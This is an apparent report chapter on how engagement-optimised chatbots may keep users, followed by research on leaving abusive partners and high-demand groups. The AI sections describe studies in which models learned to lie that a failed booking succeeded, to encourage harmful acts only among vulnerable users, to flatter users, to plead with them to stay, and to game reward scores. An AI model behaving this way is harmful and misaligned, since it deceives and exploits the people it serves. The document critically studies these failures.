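### When a chatbot's reward counts return visits

Training can change a chatbot much faster than selection changes groups. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the score counts return visits, training favours the policy π (the model's way of choosing replies) with the highest value of

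J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Here R₁ is 1 if the user comes back in the first week and 0 if she doesn't, R₂ is the same for the second week, and so on for T weeks. E means the average over many users, so J is the expected number of future sessions. The formula doesn't include her reasons for coming back. A reply can raise J by making the sessions more useful, but also by making her feel guilty about leaving or less interested in her friends.

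This invented example compares two policies for responding to a woman who has fallen out with her friends. The helpful policy encourages her to make up with them. Each session is worth 5 to her, and she has an 80% chance of returning each week. The isolating policy agrees with all her complaints about them, and each session is worth only 2. Her chance of returning is 70% in the first week, but as her friendships fade it rises to 80% in the second week and 90% each week after that. Under either policy, if she misses a week, she never returns.

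| Weeks counted (T) | Expected sessions, helpful policy | Expected sessions, isolating policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| 6 | 2.95 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 4.13 |
| No limit | 4.00 | 6.30 |

With no limit, she has 6.3 sessions under the isolating policy instead of 4, but their total value to her is 12.6 instead of 20, and she has lost her friends. A developer who counted only the first five weeks would have preferred the helpful policy.

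Training that scores each reply by what the user does in the next few minutes is unlikely to produce a tactic that takes weeks to work. But developers also choose between finished versions of a model through A/B testing, in which they give the versions to different users and compare the results. If the test runs long enough, they can select a version that isolates people without having trained any model to do so.

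### Chai and Meta

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt by Chai Research to optimise for engagement. Chai's app lets people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The researchers started with a small language model that they had trained further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then built a reward model, a second model that predicted from past conversations how users would react to a reply. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. The chatbot itself did not change, so this was selection among replies rather than reinforcement learning.

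The team tested three versions of the reward model on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model. Retention is the share of users active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
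| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would bring that to about 13.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. Avoiding replies that users wanted to replace hardly lengthened conversations, but it doubled the gain in retention. Much of that gain could therefore come from ordinary satisfaction (S), since people come back to a chatbot that annoys them less. Irvine and colleagues could not have distinguished this from a rise in exit costs (C) or a fall in alternatives (A), because they measured only what people did in the app.

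Meta has since done something similar with much larger models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated goal was to increase how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them (depth). It trained the models mostly on annotators' judgments of which reply was more engaging, and used predictions of whether a user would carry on within ten minutes to help select training examples. Meta ran a seven-day A/B test on each of the eight versions it released to the public. Seven of them increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

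Version 12 was the exception. In a comparison of replies to real users' messages, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's an unusually high 70.7% of the time. But breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to write replies that scored well rather than replies people liked, partly, it seems, by using far more emojis. The team noticed because engagement fell, and corrected later versions. The same test would have missed an undesirable habit that increased engagement. A week is also too short to detect whether users are slowly losing friends, although that makes it less likely that Meta accidentally selected versions that isolate people.

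Another Meta team trained a model to write replies that earn a signal users give deliberately, the heart emoji they can attach to a reply from Meta's AI assistant (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The team chose hearts partly because hearts predicted retention. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The link may not be causal, since people who already like an assistant will both send hearts and come back. In an A/B test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained with no weight on hearts.

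People often send a heart to end a conversation warmly. The model learned this pattern and, when the team put too much weight on hearts, began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Nobody had planned this either, and the companion apps in the farewell audit did the opposite. A reward linked to retention can evidently train a model to let people leave, if doing so earns the reward.

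### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Chai's and Meta's tests averaged results over very large numbers of users, which could hide serious effects on a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users. They repeatedly trained a separate small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on conversations that these simulated users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down.

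In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved if it encouraged them. The model's replies were almost all harmless at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage these users. In another setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

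The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond to harmful encouragement in this way. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. This earned the most reward, because encouraging everyone would have lost approval from the other 98%. The descriptions of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed those hints.

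Safety measures helped only partly. The model still targeted vulnerable users even when up to 75% of its training data was safety examples. In the booking task, using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying. But the model began talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

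All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers had designed them to reward bad behaviour. The model was also rewarded for approval within one or two turns, not for return visits. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a small minority of users, but not how often this happens in products. The studies of Meta's assistant and of ChatGPT (discussed below) used feedback from real people. Both found side effects that nobody had wanted, but neither tested whether a model treated vulnerable users differently.

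For companion apps, the most relevant minority may be users who are close to leaving. If a model learned to plead only with them to stay, the average user would notice nothing and a general test would probably miss it.

### When the AI changes what the user wants

So far the user's preferences have stayed the same while the model learned to satisfy or exploit them. A companion could also change the preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this possibility mathematically. In the usual theory, a fixed function R scores each action. They replace it with R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change θ. A system that scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment then maximises

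R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + … + R_θT

In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first theory scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later one scores +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so any system that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. The paper also proves that, in a simple class of cases where the change to a person is permanent, a system that looks far enough ahead will always cause the change if it makes the person sufficiently easier to please.

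Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some influence gets results immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead will avoid it. Scoring everything by the person's original preferences fails when those preferences change. Someone who downloads an AI companion during a lonely winter may want company every evening, and a system that kept following that preference would go on filling her evenings after she wanted to go out again. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and conclude that each one either risks unwanted influence or makes the AI so cautious that it does very little.

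This makes it hard to apply the test for self-reinforcing influence, which is whether someone would return if she could leave without losing anything and still had her alternatives. Suppose a year with an AI companion has made a user find her friends tiresome. She has given up nothing she now wants, but by her old preferences she has lost her alternatives. Neither the formula nor the test determines which preferences should count, although it seems reasonable to give less weight to a preference that the companion produced and benefits from.

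The mathematics also doesn't show that real companions change what people want. A trial by Kirk and colleagues provides some evidence that they do, since a month with a warm model made participants more interested in AI companionship. But the model did not learn from participants during the trial, so the result doesn't show that training exploits such changes.

### The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

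OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case of a company selecting a flattering chatbot because users liked it. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it.

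Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and compared them in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The claim about daily return rests on those four people, since OpenAI says only that such tests look at feedback, preferences and "usage patterns".

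The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the model's behaviour seemed slightly wrong to some of them. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

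OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses, and one got it to say that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. The company said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

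The reversal was only partial, because OpenAI went back to a late-March version, GG, that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because the model was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. In August the company replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting people choose a friendlier personality.

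When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether on 13 February 2026, some users protested. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which it estimated could be about 100,000 people. That assumes 100 million daily users. If OpenAI's percentage referred to its roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025, the number would be about 800,000.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have set out to make ChatGPT flatter people. The flattery came from training on what users approved of, and the A/B test then favored a version that had a lot of it. But people made the final decision to release that version, after colleagues had objected. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI looks at whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That inference is fair for a tool that fixes spreadsheets but much weaker for a confidant,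 because people also come back when their alternatives get worse or leaving gets harder.

### Whether manipulation drives customers away

A company that manipulates its users might lose them, and ChatGPT's users did object to HH within days. Some evidence from companion apps supports this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* says these apps have long sessions but high long-run churn, meaning that a large share of users eventually stop using them. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use AI for mental health support, said that learning about manipulative goodbyes had begun to "push me away from those platforms".

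High churn shows that most people can leave, as it does for religious groups, but manipulation may still be profitable. Suppose a tactic makes 100 of an app's 1,000 users quit three sessions earlier than they otherwise would, but keeps ten others for an extra 100 sessions each. The company loses 300 sessions and gains 1,000, so total use rises even though churn does too.

Whether optimising over a longer period discourages a tactic also depends on how the tactic works. Readers come to distrust clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer periods, according to Carroll and colleagues. But isolation gives the user more reason to come back the longer it continues. The person in the interview study left because they had discovered the tactic, and someone who hasn't noticed it doesn't have that reason to leave.

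Absolute retention rates would help to settle this, but Chai and Meta give only relative changes. Two companies could report the same improvement even if one keeps 2% of its users for a year and the other keeps 40%. Readers would also need to know how the remaining users were doing and what those who left thought of the app.

Flourish, the wellness app that gave no manipulative farewells in the audit, shows that a companion can do without them. It also had less to gain from keeping people online, because at the time it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras, and three of the others also carried advertising. It is less clear whether such an app can compete. The Flourish data in the same research cover 20,810 completed conversations over a year, or about 57 a day, while Chai reported millions of daily users in 2023. The comparison is rough, because the data may not include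 every conversation and Flourish was newer. But if users and investors favour the apps that hold attention best, apps like Flourish could remain rare even though companies are free to build them.

### Design, training or imitation

When an AI companion begs a user to stay, the company may have instructed it to, training may have rewarded it for begging, or the model may be imitating the lovers in novels and films who beg each other not to go. Williams and colleagues note that even for sycophancy, which researchers have studied much more, it is unclear how much comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text that models learn from.

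An investigator could look for evidence of deliberate design in the hidden instructions a company gives its characters, or in internal messages about how the characters should respond when a user says goodbye. If removing an instruction stops the characters from pleading with users to stay, that instruction probably caused it.

If training causes the pleading, it should become more common as training proceeds, or when developers put more weight on engagement. Han and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training otherwise identical models with no weight, a little weight and more weight on hearts. A company could vary the weight on return visits in the same way and count how often each model pleads.

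If imitation is enough to produce pleading, a model that has only learned to predict text should plead with users to stay about as often as the finished product does when both play the same character. *INTIMA* (2025), a set of 368 test prompts based on Reddit posts about AI companionship, measures whether a model encourages or resists a user's attempts to bond with it. Running such prompts on a model before and after each stage of training would show at which stage the behaviour appears, although the test would also need prompts in which users say goodbye after a long relationship.

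Evidence from outside the companies is harder to interpret. The large differences between apps in the farewell audit suggest that imitation isn't the whole explanation, but they could also reflect the apps' different models and characters. Kirk and colleagues estimate that models have become more relationship-seeking by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. That trend could have come from training on short-term approval or from developers wanting friendlier products.

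These causes can also combine. A model may first produce a plea to stay because its training text contains thousands of them, and further training may then make such pleas more common because users stay when they see them. If an employee sees the test results and leaves the pleas in, the company has chosen to keep the tactic, even though nobody there invented it.

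## What helped people leave groups and abusive partners

Leaving, being safe and being well are separate outcomes, and most studies measure only one or two of them. A woman might leave a man who goes on assaulting her, or stay with one who assaults her less often, and in either case still be depressed a year later. The studies also differ in quality. Researchers have tested help for abused women in randomised trials, whereas most of the evidence on high-demand groups comes from people recalling how they left.

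Leaving an abusive partner doesn't reliably prevent later abuse, which may come from someone else. *Does leaving an abusive partner lead to a decline in victimization?* surveyed young Australians at 21 and again at 30. Among the women who had reported abuse at 21, 17.8% of those who had since changed partners reported abuse in the past year at 30, compared with 22.4% of those who had stayed. The difference was not significant, but with only about 300 women, the estimate is compatible with leaving more than halving the odds of later abuse or raising them by a third. A single slap was enough to count as abuse, and the survey probably reached few women in severe danger, so the findings are not a reason for women in severe danger to stay.

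### Lowering the cost of leaving

Until the late 1960s, most American states granted a divorce only if both spouses agreed or one proved that the other was at fault. Many states then began to let either spouse end the marriage alone, which economists call unilateral divorce. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers compared states before and after this change in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006). They estimated that the change reduced suicide among women by 8% to 16%, violence between spouses by about 30%, and killings of women by their partners by about 10%, though they were less sure of the last figure.

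Violence can fall in this way even if few more wives leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a marriage without violence is worth 6 to a woman, life alone is worth 5, and the burden of getting a divorce is 4. Under the rule S + C > A, she stays until violence lowers the marriage's value to her by more than 5. If a new law reduces the burden of divorce to 1, she will leave once violence lowers that value by more than 2, so a husband who wants to keep her has to restrain himself.

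The suicide result has held up better than the one on violence. Andrew Goodman-Bacon (2021) used the suicide data to show that a common way of estimating the average effect of such reforms understates the fall in suicides, because it compares states that reformed later with states that had already reformed. The figures on violence came from surveys in only two years, 1976 and 1985, so nobody can check whether violence was already falling faster in some states.

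Later reforms elsewhere had mixed results. Spain made divorce much easier in 2005, and Pablo Brassiolo (2016) found that violence fell by around 30% among married couples compared with unmarried ones. But Aixa García-Ramos (2021) found that violence rose after Mexican states introduced unilateral divorce. One possible reason is that a wife with no income can't easily use the right to leave, but her husband may still resent her having it.

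Japan has tried to make it easier for people who leave religious groups to recover money they donated. In July 2022, a man shot and killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe, whom he associated with the Unification Church. The man's mother had given the church about ¥100 million. That December, parliament passed a law that forbids organisations to raise money by frightening people with claims of spiritual insight, or to ask them to borrow money or sell their homes to donate. Donors can cancel gifts obtained by some of these methods, and dependent relatives can sometimes reclaim money they need for their own support.

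A member who hands over her savings can therefore get some of them back, unlike the man who gave his farm to a commune. But she has to believe that the group frightened her into giving, and a committed member is unlikely to think so. The law may therefore mainly help people who have already begun to doubt. Refund totals wouldn't show whether the prospect of a refund helped anyone leave.

### Improving life outside the relationship

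The best-known trial of help for abused women tried to improve their alternatives. In *Reducing violence using community-based advocacy for women with abusive partners*, Sullivan and Bybee (1999) randomly assigned about half of 278 women who had just left a Michigan shelter to work with an advocate for ten weeks. The advocates were female undergraduates taking a course in community psychology. According to VAWnet, an American online library on domestic violence, they worked six to eight hours a week, helping women find things such as housing, a job, legal advice or medical care.

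*Using Longitudinal Data to Understand the Trajectory of Intimate Violence Over Time* (Sullivan and Bybee, 2004) reports that 76% of the women who had an advocate experienced violence at least once over the next two years, compared with 89% of the others. The programme therefore seems to have spared about one in eight of the women who had an advocate from any violence during that time. That is a large effect for ten weeks of students' time, although most of the women still experienced violence. The researchers kept in touch with about 95% of the women, so dropouts can't explain the result.

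The women with advocates found it easier to get what they needed and had more support from other people. They then reported better lives, and the violence fell afterwards. Women who stayed with their partners also faced less violence after the first six months if they'd had an advocate. Perhaps their partners realised that the women could now manage alone, as in the divorce example. But Sullivan and Bybee randomised only who got an advocate, so the explanation is less certain than the overall effect.

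The researchers' main grant paid for two years of interviews, but they followed the first 124 women for a third year (Sullivan and Bybee, 2000, *Using a Longitudinal Data Set to Further Our Understanding of the Trajectory*). By then the protection against violence seems to have faded, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in so small a group. *Predicting re-victimization of battered women 3 years after exiting shelter* found that women were at lower risk in the third year if they'd had a job and a better quality of life a year earlier, and at higher risk if they'd had trouble getting help or knew people who made their lives difficult. Improving a woman's alternatives for ten weeks doesn't guarantee that they will stay improved.

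*A systematic review of intimate partner violence interventions* (Ogbe, Harmon and colleagues, 2020) summarises a trial that reported whether women left their partners. In that trial, DePrince and colleagues (2012) studied 236 women and compared giving them referrals to services with having a community advocate phone them. The women who got the phone calls were more likely to have left the relationship a year later, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much further aggression they experienced.

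Carol Rivas and colleagues' 2015 Cochrane review, *Advocacy Interventions to Reduce or Eliminate Violence*, covered 13 trials with 2,141 participants. The help ranged from a 30-minute conversation to 80 hours of support, and the trials were too different to pool most of the results. The review found weak evidence that intensive advocacy reduces physical abuse for up to two years among women from shelters and slightly improves their quality of life. It did not reduce their depression. Brief advocacy prevented some depression among women in healthcare settings and may have reduced less severe abuse, particularly during pregnancy.

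An American government website that rates crime programmes later cited a version of this review when it changed its rating of advocacy as a way to reduce physical abuse from "Promising" to "No Effects", as *Advocacy Interventions for Women Who Experience Intimate Partner Violence Show No Effects* reports. That label is too strong, because most of the trials were too small to detect a moderate effect, and results from a half-hour talk in a clinic are weak evidence about ten weeks of practical help.

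Extra help may make less difference to women who already get plenty of support. In *The effectiveness of critical time intervention for abused women leaving women's shelters* (2018), Lako, Beijersbergen and colleagues randomly assigned 136 women in the Netherlands to either the shelters' usual care or nine months with a specially trained case manager. The case manager helped women settle into a new home, find local services and strengthen their social networks, then gradually withdrew. The programme reduced symptoms of post-traumatic stress and left fewer women with unmet needs, but it made no significant difference to quality of life, social support or further abuse.

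In this trial, most women in usual care also got help, with 86% still getting services from a shelter organisation three months after leaving the shelter. The trial also ended when the programme did, whereas the benefits in Michigan grew over the following two years. At nine months, 11% of the women with a case manager and 15% of the others reported further abuse since their last interview. With such small numbers, the trial could have missed a useful reduction in abuse.

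Advocates with the right training can also help women's mental health. For *Psychological advocacy towards healing (PATH)* (2018), Ferrari, Feder and colleagues randomly assigned 263 women using domestic violence services in Bristol and Cardiff to either ordinary advocacy or ordinary advocacy plus eight psychological sessions with an advocate. A year later, 35% of those offered the sessions were above the clinical threshold for distress, compared with 55% of the others. Only 64% of the women were still in the study by then, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

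| Help tested in the trial | Leaving | Further abuse | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student advocate for ten weeks (Sullivan and Bybee) | Not a main outcome | Less over two years | Better quality of life |
| Phone calls from an advocate instead of referrals (DePrince and colleagues) | More women had left | No clear difference | Distress fell in both groups |
| Case manager for nine months (Lako and colleagues) | Women were already leaving a shelter | No clear difference | Less post-traumatic stress, no clear difference in quality of life |
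| Eight psychological sessions (Ferrari and colleagues) | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome | Less distress and depression |

### What happens without a comparison group

Services in the UK report better figures. Carlisle, Bunce and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of UK-based support interventions and services aimed at adults*, pooled 11 studies of advocacy and five of outreach, a similar kind of community support. When their cases closed, 58.7% of people using advocacy and 46.2% of those using outreach reported that the abuse had stopped.

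Nearly all the studies lacked a comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this the services achieved. People tend to seek help when things are at their worst, so some would have been safer a few months later anyway. In one American trial that Ogbe and colleagues describe, women who saw a nurse case manager reported much less abuse after two years. Women who had only been given a card listing services did too, so a before-and-after study of either group alone would have suggested that the help worked.

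The British studies also lost track of many clients. In one data set, advocates recorded 3,672 people when they first sought help but could match only 2,311 of them to a later record. Someone who went back to her partner and stopped answering the phone probably wouldn't be among the 2,311. Cases also usually closed within a few months, so the figures can't show who was still safe two years later. Carlisle and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

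The people who run such services objected for a different reason. They told the reviewers it was unrealistic to expect all abuse to stop, and wanted credit for making it rarer or less severe. A woman whose partner used to beat her every week and now sends her abusive texts is much safer, but a measure that requires all abuse to stop counts her case as a failure.

### Housing and money

It is hard to leave an abusive partner without somewhere else to live. Cris Sullivan later led a study of "Domestic Violence Housing First", in which advocates help survivors find a home of their own and can pay directly for things such as a deposit, rent arrears or a car repair. The team followed 406 homeless or insecurely housed survivors in Washington State for two years. Those who received this help had more stable housing and less further abuse than those who received ordinary services. The study did not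 assign people at random, so the agencies may have given the money to the people it was most likely to help. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but advocates may have chosen people based on differences the study didn't measure.

Money can also reduce violence even when nobody leaves. In northern Ecuador, Melissa Hidrobo, Amber Peterman and Lori Heise (2016) studied a randomised trial that gave poor households cash, food or food vouchers for six months, mostly through women. The share of women experiencing physical or sexual violence fell by about 6 percentage points, and the three kinds of aid worked about equally well. The aid may have made it easier for women to leave, which would be a rise in alternatives (A), but it may also have given couples less to argue about, which would be a rise in satisfaction (S). The aid was meant to feed families, so the trial can't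 show what a larger payment would do for a woman trying to leave.

### Making a decision harder to reverse

A woman who wants her partner prosecuted may want to drop the case a month later, after he has apologised. The economists Anna Aizer and Pedro Dal Bó argued in *Love, Hate and Murder* (2009) that she can be helped by "no-drop" policies, under which the prosecutor continues with the case even if the victim asks to withdraw. These policies make calling the police a commitment device for a woman who expects to change her mind.

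Suppose that p is the chance that she will drop the case, b is what a prosecution is worth to her now, and r is what reporting him will cost her. She reports him if

(1 − p)b > r

With invented values of 6 for b, 2 for r and 80% for p, reporting is worth 1.2 to her, which is less than r, so she doesn't call. A no-drop policy reduces p to 0, so reporting is worth the full 6 and she calls. The policy also gives her partner less reason to pressure her to withdraw, as the men in the recorded jail calls did. However, a prosecutor may still struggle to win without her evidence.

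Aizer and Dal Bó compared American cities before and after they adopted no-drop policies. Reports of domestic violence increased, and fewer men were killed by their partners. They suggest that some women had seen killing the man as the only way to make sure they didn't go back to him, and that prosecution gave them a less terrible way to do that. The increase in reporting fits this theory, but cities that adopt no-drop policies may also start to take domestic violence more seriously in other ways. Women might then report more because they expect the police to help, whether or not they doubt they can stay away.

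The main objection to a no-drop policy is that it overrides women who have good reasons to withdraw. Suppose a woman needs the police to stop an attack. Stopping it is worth 3 to her, reporting it is worth −2, and a prosecution is worth −5 because she would lose her partner's income or fears what he would do. Calling the police leaves her 1 better off if she can drop the case but 4 worse off if she can't, so under a no-drop policy she doesn't call. Reporting can rise overall even if women like her don't call, and they may be the ones in most danger.

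Other studies partly support letting victims choose whether to go ahead with a case. In an experiment in Indianapolis in the 1980s, David Ford and Mary Jean Regoli found that women who were free to drop the charges but went ahead experienced the least further violence. Those women may have been more determined to begin with, or their partners may have taken the case more seriously because the women could have stopped it. Robert Davis and colleagues (2003) found that after prosecutors in Milwaukee began taking many more cases regardless of victims' wishes, cases took longer, convictions became less likely and victims were less satisfied.

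A woman can also choose a commitment device herself by asking a court for an order that keeps her partner away. He then risks arrest if he turns up, even on a night when she might have let him in. Victoria Holt and colleagues (2002) followed 2,691 women in Seattle and found that those with a year-long protection order had about 80% less police-reported physical violence than those without one. The women who got orders may have differed in other ways, and some may have stopped calling the police. Unlike a no-drop policy, such an order binds only women who asked for it, and they can usually ask the court to lift it.

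### The offence of coercive control

England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime in 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers a pattern of behaviour, as Stark had recommended, so no single act has to be a serious assault. Control often continues after a separation, but the law did not cover former partners living elsewhere until April 2023.

The police now record far more of these offences than they did at first, but few cases lead to a conviction. A 2021 Home Office review of the law found that most cases ended without a charge, usually because of problems with the evidence. A pattern of abuse is harder to prove than a single physical injury, and the proof relies heavily on evidence from a victim who may still live with the suspect. Charlotte Barlow and colleagues (2020) examined cases from one English police force and found that officers often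 missed the pattern because they were used to investigating one incident at a time.

It is still unclear whether the offence has helped women leave or made them safer. England and Wales introduced it everywhere at once, so researchers can't compare areas with and without it, and nobody had a good measure of how common coercive control was beforehand. The law may also have helped in ways that conviction figures don't measure. A woman who learns that there is a legal name for what her partner does may stop thinking of it as her own failure, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

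### Helping someone judge the situation

Information can change a woman's decision about leaving even when her income and her partner's behaviour stay the same. Nancy Glass and colleagues (2017) tested an online tool that asked abused American women about their priorities, estimated how much danger they were in and suggested a safety plan. After a year, 63% of the women who used it had left their partners, compared with 53% of those who used an ordinary safety website. The two groups did not differ significantly in the violence they experienced or in their mental health.

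*Longitudinal impacts of an online safety and health intervention for women*, a Canadian trial with 462 women, compared a similar tailored tool with general information. Both groups improved by about the same amount, so tailoring may add little beyond clear information and a private place to think.

These tools help a woman reach her own decision, which may be to stay. *Trauma- and Violence-Informed Care* notes that two reviews of support for abused women recommend not assuming that leaving is safer or that every woman wants to leave. Families trying to get a relative out of a high-demand group have often assumed the opposite.

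### Deprogramming

Deprogramming grew out of the belief that members of new religions were brainwashed and so couldn't decide to leave. Ted Patrick, who began the practice in the US in the early 1970s, claimed in 1980 that parents and other relatives had hired him more than 2,000 times. Deprogrammers typically kidnapped the member, then argued against the member's beliefs for days or weeks in a locked house or motel room. Some former members said this had freed them. Others described beatings, threats with guns and sexual assault.

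Michael Langone (1984), a psychologist and critic of such groups, surveyed parents about what had happened to their children. Of 62 people who had been through deprogramming, about 63% left their group for good and the rest went back. This is weak evidence that deprogramming worked, because on Barker's figures about 60% of the people who joined the Unification Church left by themselves within two years.

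The two figures aren't strictly comparable. Deprogramming got people out within days rather than two years, and some of them had been members for a long time and might never have left otherwise. But the parents in Langone's study were in touch with organisations that opposed these groups, and those who had paid for a kidnapping had reason to believe it had worked. Deprogramming may have speeded up some departures, but the figures don't show that it freed many people who would have stayed for life.

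A captive also has a reason to say he has changed his mind, because it may get him released. Kathy Crampton's deprogramming from a group called the Love Family appeared on American television in 1974. It had apparently succeeded, but she went back to the group shortly afterwards. In Japan, relatives of Toru Goto, a member of the Unification Church, confined him in apartments for more than 12 years without getting him to renounce the church. They released him in 2008, and he later won damages in court.

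Deprogramming also gave relatives a way to punish choices that had nothing to do with religion. The parents of Susan Wirth, a 35-year-old teacher, objected to her left-wing politics and paid $27,000 to have her kidnapped. Her captors handcuffed her to a bed for two weeks. Another couple hired deprogrammers to end their adult daughter's relationship with a woman. If a family treats a daughter's disagreement as proof that she can't think for herself, nothing she says can prove otherwise. This reasoning has the same flaw as a group doctrine that treats every doubt as a fault in the doubter.

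For years, American courts and police were often lenient toward deprogrammers. Judges sometimes gave parents legal control over their adult children. New York's legislature twice passed a bill that would have allowed deprogramming, but the governor vetoed it both times. Patrick nevertheless went to prison. In 1995 a jury awarded Jason Scott, a member of a Pentecostal church, more than $3 million against the deprogrammer Rick Ross, and found that the Cult Awareness Network, the leading group opposed to such movements, had conspired with him. The network's $1 million share of the damages drove it into bankruptcy, and forcible deprogramming largely ended in the US.

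### Leaving alone or with a counsellor

Exit counselling replaced deprogramming. At the family's request, a counsellor, often a former member, meets the current member, explains who he is, and talks about the group's history and methods. The member can leave at any time, which removes the worst ethical problem with deprogramming, although families sometimes bring the member to the first meeting without saying what it is for.

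James Lewis and David Bromley (1987) compared all three ways of leaving in a survey of 154 former members. People who had left without counselling reported the fewest symptoms such as nightmares and feeling detached from reality. Those who had voluntary counselling reported more, and those who had been deprogrammed reported the most. Lewis and Bromley argued that much of the damage clinicians attributed to the groups came from the way people had left them.

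A survey of people who have already left a group can't separate the possible causes of their distress. A kidnapping could cause nightmares, but families are also more likely to call a counsellor when a group seems dangerous, and people are more likely to accept counselling when they are already distressed. The survey also can't show whether exit counselling helps members leave, because it includes nobody who listened to a counsellor and stayed. Testing this would require a trial in which families who ask for help either get a counsellor immediately or join a waiting list, and researchers follow the member in both cases.

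Most people leave without either. For *Leaving Cults* (1987), the sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left three controversial groups voluntarily and 45 who were still members. The leavers' doubts tended to grow after they had spent time away from the group, become close to one other person in it, or seen leaders break their own rules. Two thirds of the leavers said they felt wiser for the experience, and 9% said the group had duped or brainwashed them.

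These events would undermine the closed explanations that some groups give for doubt. Time away lets a member see whether outsiders are as bad as the group says, and a partner or close friend gives her someone to compare her impressions with. But the former members Wright studied were explaining their decisions in hindsight, and people often find a clear reason for a choice only after making it.

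### Families, former members and practical help

Wright's comparison with current members is more useful for judging what families can do. He and Elizabeth Piper (1986) found that people were more likely to have left if they had been close to their parents as teenagers and if their parents disapproved of the group. This doesn't show that parents should express more disapproval, because disapproval from a parent the member trusts is different from disapproval from one she already avoids, and a member who has decided to leave may remember her childhood more warmly. The safer conclusion is that parents can stay in touch without pretending to approve.

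Contact with people outside the group also gives a member somewhere to go after leaving. Hadding and colleagues interviewed 11 Swedish former members. One described old friendships "coming back" after they had seemed permanently lost. Others described years of loneliness, and one had wanted to return to the group because they missed their friends and the feeling of belonging. A relative who has phoned every month for ten years, without arguing each time, can offer some of that belonging straight away.

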